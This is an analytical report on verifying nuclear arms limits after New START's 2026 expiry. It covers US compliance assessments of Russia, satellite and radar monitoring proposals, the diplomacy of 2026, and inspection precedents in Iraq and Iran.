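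This suggests that the loss of inspections mattered more once Russia's declared total approached the limit. Relations had also collapsed in the meantime, so the department may have been less willing to give Russia the benefit of the doubt.

The department made another assessment as of 1 July 2023, four months after Russia stopped sending notifications. It still saw no significant activity above the limits. But it warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia kept ignoring the verification rules, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. The department promised to tell two Senate committees immediately if it saw signs that Russia was breaking out of the limits.

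The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), issued that January, covered 2024. The department had "high confidence" that there was no "large-scale" activity above the limits. But it thought Russia was probably near the warhead ceiling for most of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. It called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to American national security, and put further details in a classified annex.

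The department had "high confidence" only that there had been no large breach. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. In 2023 it had ruled out "significant" activity above the limits, but it now ruled out only "large-scale" activity. The new wording is looser, because a breach can be significant without being large, though this may have been only a change in drafting.

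The Senate had also asked for details of each side's reductions. The department could list the six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident first stages that the United States had eliminated in 2024, but it had no Russian figures. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits but declined to discuss American concerns about whether it was doing so.

The department did not explain publicly how Russia might have exceeded the limit, but timing may have been the cause. The number of deployed warheads changes whenever crews move missiles in or out of launchers, for example when they unload a submarine before long maintenance. If a submarine had 16 missiles with four warheads each, reloading it would add 64 to the total. A country already at 1,549 could go over the limit for a few weeks by loading one submarine before unloading another. A few dozen extra warheads would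 have given Russia little military benefit, so careless scheduling seems at least as plausible as deliberate cheating.

The accusation may since have become stronger. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, writes that the State Department revealed in 2026 that Russia had "likely exceeded" the central limits more than once over the last few years. That would go further than "may have exceeded" and extend the problem beyond 2024, but Schneider cites no document for it. In a speech in Geneva the day after the treaty expired, the under secretary of state for arms control described the treaty's faults at length and complained of "serial Russian violations", but did not say that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

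### Why satellites can count launchers but not warheads

Launchers are large, and building them leaves traces. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), a study by a Princeton physicist and a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of the American Minuteman silo, which is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide. Digging one produces roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, independent analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Countries generally build mobile launchers, submarines and bombers at a few well-known plants, which satellites can watch.

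Adding a warhead to a missile changes little that a satellite can photograph. Crews work beneath the shroud that covers the missile's nose, often inside a silo or a closed building. A satellite may photograph the crane and lorries beside an open silo, but crews also need this equipment for routine maintenance. Analysts might therefore know that crews had worked on a missile, but not whether it now carried three warheads or six.

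New START dealt with this problem through declarations, notifications and spot checks. The State Department says these measures provided information that national technical means alone could not.

Russia's last declaration dates from September 2022, and it becomes less useful every year. If crews opened a random tenth of Russia's missiles each year to service or replace them, analysts would be unsure how many warheads were on 10 per cent of the missiles after one year. After five years that share would be 41 per cent, because crews would have opened that many at least once (1 − 0.9^5). Missile types that entered service after March 2020 would be harder still to assess, because American inspectors have never counted the warheads on one.

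A government that wanted a larger force would have its crews only add warheads, so the error in the estimated total would grow with every missile they opened. If crews instead sometimes added warheads and sometimes removed them, many of the changes would cancel out, and the estimate would still be fairly accurate.

The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) similarly concluded that each side could probably monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with "fairly high confidence" by national technical means, but would become less confident over time about deployed warheads.

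The space on its missiles limits how many warheads Russia could have added. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to those on its submarines. Schneider argues that the true figures are much higher because the federation wrongly assumes new Russian missiles can carry no more than the Soviet ones they replaced. He says Russia's strategic forces could have as many as 2,000 more warheads than the federation estimates. Without inspections, it is hard to show publicly which estimate is closer.

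US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, published its own estimate in 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for strategic weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says the US government had not disclosed such a figure for more than three decades. The 2,600 is about a thousand more than New START allowed Russia to deploy, partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia therefore had enough warheads to exceed the treaty limit, but the estimate does not show how many were on missiles.

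### The proposal for cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda published their study in November 2025, three months before New START expired. They assumed that Russia would not readmit inspectors soon and proposed verifying limits through cooperative technical means, which is remote monitoring with active help from the country being monitored. Each country would open, mark and display its weapons for the other's satellites, in addition to not interfering with those satellites, as earlier treaties had required.

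The two countries would begin by reaffirming New START's central limits and resuming their exchanges of data and notifications. They would also set up a joint body to settle disputes. The agreement could be a treaty or a political arrangement with no legal force. A political arrangement would not need ratification, and other nuclear powers could join it. New START already included some cooperation of this kind. A country that scrapped a heavy bomber by cutting up its fuselage had to leave the pieces in the open for at least 60 days so that satellites could see them.

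#### Opening silos and submarine hatches

To find out whether a launcher held a missile, the inspecting side would choose a silo or a submarine in port and specify a time when a satellite would pass overhead. The host would open the silo door or the submarine's hatches at that time, and could cover any parts of the interior that the agreement did not concern. Each side could make a limited number of these checks a year.

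The detail visible in a satellite image depends on its resolution, roughly the width of ground that each pixel covers. Many of the best commercial images have a resolution of 30 centimetres. A 7.6-metre silo opening would be about 25 pixels across at that resolution and 76 pixels across at 10 centimetres.

Morić and Korda show commercial satellite images, at 30-centimetre resolution, of open silos and submarine hatches. They could see five bumps inside the submarine's open tubes but could not tell whether these were missile canisters or seals to keep out water. They do not know whether commercial satellites can reliably show that a silo is loaded.

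Government satellites take sharper images than commercial ones. In August 2019, President Trump tweeted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. Outside analysts concluded that it probably came from an American KH-11 spy satellite, and that such satellites had a resolution of 10 centimetres or better. Morić and Korda think images this sharp could feasibly show whether a silo was loaded, if the weather was clear and the host country cooperated.

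Commercial satellite companies are catching up with governments in image resolution. Maxar and Airbus use software to sharpen their images to what they say is equivalent to 15-centimetre resolution, although software cannot recover detail the camera never recorded. In 2021 Albedo obtained an American licence to sell images with a resolution of about 10 centimetres.

Morić and Korda reproduce a 1996 US government table of the resolution needed for different tasks. Some of its figures are decades old, but they consider it still useful. These are the rows most relevant to their proposal:

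| Target | Detect | Identify general type | Identify precisely | Describe size and layout | Analyse technically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sites | 3 m | 1.5 m | 60 cm | 30 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 15 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Vehicles | 1.5 m | 60 cm | 30 cm | 6 cm | 4.5 mm |
| Nuclear weapons components | 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 30 cm | 3 cm | 1.5 mm |

By these figures, a 30-centimetre image is sharp enough for an analyst to describe the layout of a missile site, but even a 10-centimetre image is too coarse to describe the components of a nuclear weapon. That limit would reassure a host country worried about its secrets.

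#### Watching with radar

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes, so it also works at night and through cloud. It is particularly good at detecting metal objects, such as the cranes and transporters that crews use to load missiles.

A 2000 report from Sandia National Laboratories estimated that crews needed about 12 hours to load an SS-18 missile into its silo. Because satellite orbits are predictable, a cheating government could try to do the work between passes. The other side would therefore need images more often than every 12 hours, but they would not have to be very sharp. A resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres is enough to show the support vehicles, and 1.2 to 2.5 metres an open silo door. Simulations by Morić suggest that commercial satellites alone could provide such images.

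Radar can also reveal activity that took place between passes. By comparing the echoes from two passes, analysts can detect slight disturbances in the ground, including tyre tracks. They used this method to find the tracks of military vehicles near a base at Yelnya, in Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Morić and Korda suggest using the same method at warhead storage sites, which New START inspectors could not enter. The host could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them. A lorry would disturb the sand or move the chains, and the next radar image would show the change. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would slow the removal of weapons and force the host to bring in heavy equipment. These measures could extend monitoring to shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit.

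#### Marking mobile launchers and bombers

Mobile launchers usually stay in sheds when they are not on patrol. Under the proposal, the host would bring them into the open at agreed times or when the other side asked, each marked with an alphanumeric code. If the host thought individual codes revealed too much, it could put the same marking on every launcher at a base and remove the markings before the launchers went on patrol. The other side could then count the launchers but not track a particular one.

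New START inspections had not worked perfectly for mobile launchers either. After the inspectors named a base, Russia had an hour before it had to stop launchers from leaving. Morić and Korda, citing the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, say Russia could often move launchers out in that time.

Bombers would have codes on their wings or fuselage. Software would count and classify the parked aircraft in radar images, and satellites with sharper cameras would read the codes on clear days. Without codes, small differences between aircraft can be hard to see. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a distinctive fin on each side, but it is only about 30 centimetres long, the width of a single pixel in a good commercial image.

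#### Counting the warheads

The simplest way to limit warheads without inspectors would be to assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as START I did. Each side could then multiply that figure by the number of missiles of that type, which satellites can help to count.

Choosing the number is difficult. If it reflects what a missile normally carries, the host could add warheads without changing the official total. START I allowed inspectors to check for this, but the new agreement would not. If the number is the most a missile can carry, the host cannot cheat by adding warheads, but the official totals would be much higher than the real ones. Russia's total would rise by 600 to 700 and the American total by well over 1,000, based on the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of spare capacity. The two countries would have to negotiate a limit higher than 1,550 or get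 rid of many missiles.

Morić and Korda also propose counting re-entry vehicles by satellite. The inspecting side would choose a deployed missile and a time. Crews would remove the missile's front section, take off its shroud and display the re-entry vehicles next to the launcher while the satellite passed. A soft cover could protect the re-entry vehicles from the weather until the satellite pass.

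A re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre wide at its base, so it would be about two pixels across at 30-centimetre resolution and five at 10-centimetre resolution. A reliable count would probably require a government satellite. Morić and Korda argue that the host would not have to hide the shape of the re-entry vehicles, because a satellite hundreds of kilometres away could not measure the vehicles or determine what they were made of. The United States has published much clearer photographs, with technicians standing beside the re-entry vehicles.

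Displaying the warheads uncovered would also avoid an old dispute. Russian inspectors had complained about the hard covers that Americans put over Trident II warheads, fearing that the covers could hide more than eight. Since nobody would have to travel, each side might also accept more than the ten warhead checks a year that New START allowed.

### Objections to the proposal

A satellite cannot tell whether a displayed cone contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy. Morić and Korda accept this but argue that counting the cones would still give an upper limit on the number of warheads. A host has little reason to present an empty cone as a warhead, because it would use up part of its allowance. Their argument is convincing for a treaty that limits deployed warheads, since a cheating government would want the count to be too low.

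A greater weakness of the proposal is that the host's crews would know which missile the other side had chosen and could remove extra warheads before the satellite arrived. Under New START, inspectors could watch the silo from the moment the door opened and search the room where crews prepared the missile's front section. Morić and Korda say the host would learn of the choice too late to remove warheads, but the time crews needed to open the silo and prepare the display might also be enough to take one off. Frequent radar images could show unusual vehicles at the site, but not what the crew was doing under a cover.

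A host could also use inflatable objects or covers to make an empty silo look loaded, or a loaded one look empty. Morić and Korda suggest painting missile shrouds in distinctive colours, lighting the inside of silos and putting radar reflectors in empty ones. These measures would help an honest government show that it was complying, but would be less useful against a dishonest one, which could paint a dummy or put a reflector on top of a missile.

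Morić and Korda concede that their system would at first be less likely than inspections to detect cheating, but they expect it to improve as analysts learn each side's normal patterns of activity. A government might disguise one loading operation as maintenance, but an unusual number of them would look suspicious. They think that a build-up large enough to matter strategically would still be detectable.

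The political obstacle is harder to overcome. The proposal starts with the exchanges of data and notifications that Russia stopped in 2023, and in September 2025 Russia offered only to keep observing the treaty's limits for a year, without verification. Morić and Korda reply that Russia's main objection is to inspectors on its territory, so a system without them should be easier to negotiate. Russia's conduct partly supports this. It sent its data as usual in September 2022, a month after it barred inspectors, but stopped the following year, even though sending data had not required it to admit any Americans. Opening a silo at Washington's request would be a bigger concession than sending a list. With Ukraine attacking its air bases, Russia might also refuse to park bombers where satellites could identify them.

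Critics of New START would probably consider the proposal far too weak, because they thought the treaty was hard to verify even with inspections. Paula DeSutter, the former assistant secretary of state for verification, rated its verifiability "very, very low", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023). In 2010, Senator Christopher Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said the United States "cannot reliably verify" the limit of 1,550 warheads (quoted in Schneider). Bond had seen the classified intelligence, so his opinion carries some weight, but he was also arguing against ratification.

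American officials had been planning for more intrusive verification. In 2023, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed technologies for verifying future treaties. Citing GAO's work, Morić and Korda write that the US nuclear weapons agency had hoped to keep New START's methods and add new equipment, such as detectors that could compare a warhead's radiation with a known pattern. They think a treaty with such measures is unlikely in the short term. They mean their own proposal as an interim arrangement and would like inspections to resume when relations improve.

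### What inspections would have added

Morić and Korda cite the State Department's report on 2024 in support of their proposal. They say it shows that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection, even without Russian cooperation. The last inspections had in fact taken place nearly five years before the end of 2024, though Russia had continued to supply data for more than half of that time.

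Their conclusion goes further than the evidence. The United States found no sign of a large breach during these years. But if Russia stayed close to the limit, there were never several hundred extra warheads to detect, so finding none does not prove that American satellites could have detected them. The State Department was confident that it would have noticed a large breach, but it did not publish its reasons.

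The possible excess in 2024 is better evidence of what the Americans could do without inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists says the finding came from national technical means. If so, American analysts could estimate Russia's deployed warheads closely enough to tell that any excess was small, but not whether there was one. Inspections and data exchanges would therefore have been most useful for detecting small violations, at least while Russia was not secretly building up its forces.

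The State Department said that inspections, data and notifications would not have eliminated all uncertainty about 2024 but would have been "uniquely valuable". It assessed all three together, so its statement does not show how much inspections alone would have contributed.

Inspections alone would probably not have settled whether Russia's missiles carried extra warheads. If 4 per cent of the missiles had carried one, ten random checks would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it. A declared total and notifications of when missiles entered and left service would have been more useful. Russia could have given false figures, but the risk of inspectors catching a mismatch was one reason not to. Much of the value of inspections therefore lay in making Russia's declarations more believable.

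Refusing inspections also left Russia with no good way to prove it was keeping to the limits, if it was. Schneider wrote in 2026 that Russia had probably loaded extra warheads in secret, and Moscow could answer such claims only with assurances. Morić and Korda suggest that a refusal to cooperate or answer questions is a better sign of noncompliance than anything inspectors usually find. But Russia had stopped cooperating on almost everything in the treaty because of the war in Ukraine, so its silence about warheads was weak evidence of how many it had.

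Almost all the evidence about these years comes from the US government. The Biden administration had extended New START and wanted to preserve it, so it had reason to play down a possible breach. The National Institute for Public Policy called the administration's reassurances about 2022 "little more than wishful thinking". But the administration also wanted Russia to readmit inspectors, so it had reason to stress how much the United States was losing without them. The Trump administration rejected an extension and had more reason to emphasise Russian violations.

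Independent researchers can check only part of what the US government says. They can look for new silos in commercial satellite images, but they have few ways of counting warheads and depend partly on official estimates. When US Strategic Command published its figure for the Russian arsenal in 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists raised its own estimate, largely because of what the command had said about Russia's shorter-range weapons.

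## The treaty's expiry in February 2026 and what followed

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on American or Russian strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. The two governments could not extend it again because they had used its only extension in 2021. By December 2026 they had neither agreed to keep observing the limits without a treaty, as Putin had proposed, nor negotiated a new treaty.

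### Putin's offer and the last days of the treaty

In September 2025 the Kremlin said Russia was prepared to observe the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include inspections or any other verification. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but the Federation of American Scientists says he apparently did not respond to it before the deadline.

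On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials had negotiated overnight and might still agree to keep to the limits. Neither president had approved the arrangement, and Axios did not say whether it would include verification. Trump posted the same day that "rather than extend New START", American experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) noted that American officials later denied reports of an informal agreement.

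Moscow said that Washington never answered Putin's offer, but Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned it down. Trump did in effect refuse it, though he did so in a social media post on the last possible day. Kimball also blamed Trump for letting the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a replacement. That criticism is fair, but an American proposal might well have failed, because two days before the expiry Russia was still demanding a broad change in American policy before it would hold strategic talks.

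On 6 February, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States was prepared to expand its forces "if directed by the President". On 12 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Lavrov's position was close to Putin's offer, except that Russia could now abandon the limits whenever it decided that the United States had. Without American data or inspections, Russia would have to judge American compliance from its own intelligence and what Washington published.

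The expiry made little practical difference to inspections, which had stopped almost six years earlier, but the legal difference was larger. Until 5 February, the United States could insist that Russia had a duty to admit inspectors, and could offer to lift its own countermeasures if Russia complied. After that, Russia had no such duty, the Bilateral Consultative Commission no longer had a treaty to discuss, and inspectors could return only under a new agreement.

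Putin's offer to observe the limits for a year might have given negotiators time, but the United States would still have had to estimate Russia's deployed warheads without inspections or data from Moscow.

### How many warheads each side could add

Russia and the United States both have room on their missiles and bombers for many more warheads than New START allowed. The Federation of American Scientists made these estimates in February 2026:

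| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 800 to 900 more in theory; 400 to 500 more realistically | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available to load | Hundreds |

All 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead each. About half have a type of re-entry vehicle that would allow them to carry three. The United States could also put missiles back into 50 empty silos, though this would probably take several years.

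American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. If every missile were full, a crew could not fire fewer than eight warheads from one missile, so the federation thinks the navy would stop well short of that. Adding warheads would take many months because the submarines would have to return to port one after another.

Bombers would be the quickest to load. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and stores their weapons separately, but it keeps hundreds of those weapons at the bomber bases and could load them within days or weeks. Loading them would expose live weapons to accidents and terrorist attacks. New START would have done little to limit such loading, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried.

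If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation considers that highly unlikely and thinks it more plausible that they would add a few warheads early and then expand gradually.

The United States could also reopen the 56 submarine launch tubes it had disabled to meet New START's limits. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for this work, to begin after 1 March 2026. At the current average of four or five warheads per missile, the tubes would add 224 to 280 warheads. The federation expects the work to face strong internal opposition and to take months or years. But the funding supports Russia's long-standing complaint that the United States could restore the tubes, although doing so after the treaty expired would not violate it.

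Pressure to enlarge the American nuclear force began before the treaty expired, mainly because of concern about China as well as Russia. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a range of options for expansion. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, President Biden's senior adviser on arms control, said the country might need more deployed weapons in the coming years. Biden did not order an increase in his nuclear strategy that year, which in effect left the decision to Trump.

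DeCamp reported that by late September 2026 there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is reasonable evidence about launchers but much weaker evidence about warheads, which satellites cannot count. A large American increase would probably show up in budgets and congressional hearings, but the public would learn of a Russian one mostly from what American intelligence agencies chose to release.

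### The loss of people and working arrangements

New START inspections depended on a large supporting organisation. Each side needed trained inspectors who spoke the other's language, escorts who knew what they could show and what they had to cover, and crews for the inspection planes. The two governments also had to exchange lists of inspectors, issue visas, clear aircraft, agree on equipment and keep diagrams of every site up to date.

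Neither country has used these arrangements for an inspection since March 2020, so anyone who joined either inspection service after that has never inspected the other side's nuclear forces. The previous gap, before New START inspections began in 2011, lasted only 16 months. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in 2023.

Budget cuts have further weakened the American side. The Federation of American Scientists lists cuts at the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency. It says the country is now less able to carry out a new agreement, even if politics allowed one. The federation gives no figures for inspectors, and its list does not include the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that supplied American inspection teams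 and escorts. The cuts it describes are therefore better evidence of a reduced ability to negotiate and design a new system, and to interpret what inspectors find, than of a shortage of inspectors.

The records that inspectors could compare with a new declaration are also out of date. In 2011 the two sides exchanged a full set of data before the first New START inspections, and each could compare the other's figures with START I data from July 2009. Russia sent its last full set of data in September 2022 and has since been replacing missiles without reporting where they are. If inspectors returned in 2027, Russia would presumably declare its forces afresh, but its previous figures would be more than four years old. The inspectors would probably need to verify a new baseline by visiting each declared site before routine spot checks could be of much use.

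New START's written procedures have survived, and negotiators could reuse them almost word for word, including the rules on freezing movement at a base, covering a re-entry vehicle or testing an object for neutrons. Practical experience is harder to replace. Former inspectors brought it to the negotiations in 2009 and 2010, when they knew which covers had made warheads difficult to count and which rules had caused arguments at a silo. Fewer of them will be available each year.

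### Calls for talks

For most of 2026, Russian officials said they were interested in talks but insisted that the conditions for them did not exist. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Moscow had noticed signals that Washington might discuss some aspects of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone. He added that a full dialogue would require the United States to change its position towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026).

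On 28 September, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", because they would be long and need experts to work through the details. On 20 October, he said the two countries needed to resume their dialogue on strategic stability. The same day, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026), Ryabkov said Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control talks. The two positions are compatible if Moscow wanted talks but still insisted on American concessions first.

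Trump, by contrast, said of denuclearisation, "We're actually talking to Russia about that," and added that the United States was also talking to China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump says US is holding denuclearization talks with Russia, China*. Officials may have had informal contacts, but Ryabkov's statements show that Moscow did not regard them as negotiations.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. Their joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), had four points, on reform of the United Nations, petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the two sentences on nuclear weapons, the presidents repeated that a nuclear war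 "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Those sentences included no date for the dialogue, no proposed limits and no mention of inspection or verification.

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) described the agreements as modest. Abdalla's *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (2026) reported that Trump claimed "incredible inroads" but cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal. Ryabkov said the next day that the meeting could be a starting point. But he saw no reason to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

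Before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had set a low bar for success. Its *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders and "clear directives" to start such dialogues would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but announced no directives. Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient", noting that the three countries, with Britain and France, had been holding nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Ryabkov's remarks suggest that Kimball's caution was justified.

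Kimball proposed that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Without inspectors, the warhead promise would be much harder to check than a freeze on missiles and bombers.

### Who would have to admit inspectors

Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China, and American officials increasingly argue that limits on the United States and Russia alone fail to address China's growing arsenal. AP puts that arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

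China has never accepted treaty limits on its strategic missiles. Under a treaty with the United States and Russia, inspectors in China would have no earlier database to check, and the three countries would have to agree from scratch on which sites to declare and how to display a missile. If each country could inspect each of the other two as often as New START allowed, every country would host up to 36 inspections a year instead of 18.

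The same number of inspections would also expose a larger share of a smaller force. Ten warhead checks a year would cover 2 per cent of a force of 500 missiles but 10 per cent of a force of 100. A country with fewer missiles has more reason to worry that inspections could help an enemy find and destroy them.

Beijing refuses to take part for now. On the day New START expired, Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States and Russia. China has traditionally insisted that those two countries make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News before the summit that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. Even after such a cut, the United States would have about five times as many warheads as China has now.

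The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. He may have been showing flexibility, or he may have left it out because he was hosting the other two leaders. The Federation of American Scientists questions what Washington would offer in return for Chinese limits, and suggests the most ambitious parts of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as one possibility.

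Russia says that if the next treaty includes China, it should also include Britain and France. Negotiators could count British and French weapons towards a Western total from declarations alone, but Russia would then have to trust the figures. If Russia wanted to check them, Britain and France would presumably expect to inspect Russian bases in return. Russia has refused to host American inspectors because the United States supports Ukraine, and Britain and France support Ukraine too. Soviet inspectors visited sites in Western Europe under the INF Treaty, so the practical arrangements are less of an obstacle than the war.

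A treaty between only the United States and Russia would be the easiest to inspect, since both know the methods and have rules they could adapt. Moscow seems open to this format. Two days before the summit, Peskov said that arms control was a matter for Russia and the United States to discuss. Washington would have to postpone its demand to include China, and Moscow its demand to include Britain and France.

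### Whether inspection is on the agenda

In late 2020, the first Trump administration offered Russia a short extension of New START in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected the offer. Trump was much less specific in 2026. When Fox News asked him before the Shenzhen summit whether he would insist on nuclear inspections, he talked about his good relations with Russia and China and said he could not reveal what the governments were doing. Kommersant's *Трамп допустил проведение ядерных инспекций в России, Китае и США* (2026) said in its headline that he had allowed for the possibility of inspections, but acknowledged in the text that he had not given a precise answer.

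The Federation of American Scientists thinks it "implausible" that inspectors from any of the three countries will visit the others in the near future. But CNN reported in October 2026 that American and Chinese officials had discussed more limited visits to each other's nuclear sites, including American national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities. A source told CNN that China had first raised the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, so both governments apparently saw some value in them.

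Such invited visits to laboratories could help scientists and officials get to know one another, but unlike New START inspections, they would not give the guests a right to arrive at short notice, choose a missile and compare it with a declaration. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) reported that China was still refusing any discussion that might limit its arsenal. An American official said that Trump and Xi had not discussed the visits when they met in September.

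The United States was also willing to discuss visits to nuclear test sites, which could bear on an existing dispute with China. In February, American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the global ban on nuclear tests had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but said that its data alone could not establish the cause. The test ban treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but only once it enters into force.

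An invited visit would be a poor substitute for those inspections. The Arms Control Association notes that the seismic events took place more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur, so Americans who visited the site might still be far from the place they wanted to examine.

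## Whether inspections can be restored: Iraq, Iran and the INF Treaty

Iraq, Iran and the INF Treaty are a harder test of whether inspections can be restored than the restart of 2011, when Washington and Moscow both wanted inspections back. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been trying to return to Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, but had not succeeded by late November 2026. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, so the United States had no right to inspect when it later accused Russia of building a banned missile.

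### Iraq lets inspectors back in

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA investigated the nuclear programme, and a UN commission called UNSCOM looked for the rest. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and Iraq then refused to let them back in.

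The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors could not check the office or the palaces without learning how he was protected.

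The threat of an American invasion led Saddam Hussein to readmit inspectors. The Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply on 8 November 2002, and inspections resumed on 27 November. Robert Kelley, a former inspector, recalls that Iraq "completely reversed course" and cooperated extensively to delay an invasion (Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*).

The inspectors had to find out what Iraq had done in their absence. Iraq gave them a new declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002. They revisited known sites, looked for equipment they had recorded before 1998 and followed up tips from foreign intelligence agencies. On 7 March 2003, a little over three months after inspections resumed, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

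The inspectors could work this fast partly because the IAEA had kept a large team for Iraq, and partly because Iraq's old nuclear programme had been destroyed in the early 1990s, so they were mainly looking for signs of a new one. A nuclear weapons programme needs large plants and unusual equipment, which are hard to build and then remove without trace.

Inspectors could also correct mistakes in satellite intelligence. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council pictures of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. According to the Arms Control Association, they were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close.

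Chemical and biological weapons were harder to account for. Iraq had destroyed many of them in 1991 without inspectors present, so in 2003 there was little left to count. South Africa had created a similar problem by dismantling its nuclear weapons and destroying most of the records before inviting the IAEA to check in 1993. Kelley says this made verification especially difficult, although a small team resolved the question with the government's help. His first lesson for future disarmament is not to destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it.

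Inspectors regained access to Iraq and used it well, but they had it for less than four months. Their findings did not change American policy, and the United States invaded on 20 March 2003. Vice President Dick Cheney had called such inspections "at best useless" just before they resumed.

### What the IAEA can no longer reconstruct in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA began extra monitoring under the deal in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and a year later Iran began abandoning its commitments one by one. On 23 February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than the IAEA's ordinary rules.

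Some monitoring equipment stayed in place, but Iran restricted access to it. According to Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, by then the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board that the restrictions were "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that, as a result, the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made or currently held. It had also lost track of two of their main components, rotors and bellows, and of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency said it would not be able to restore this knowledge.

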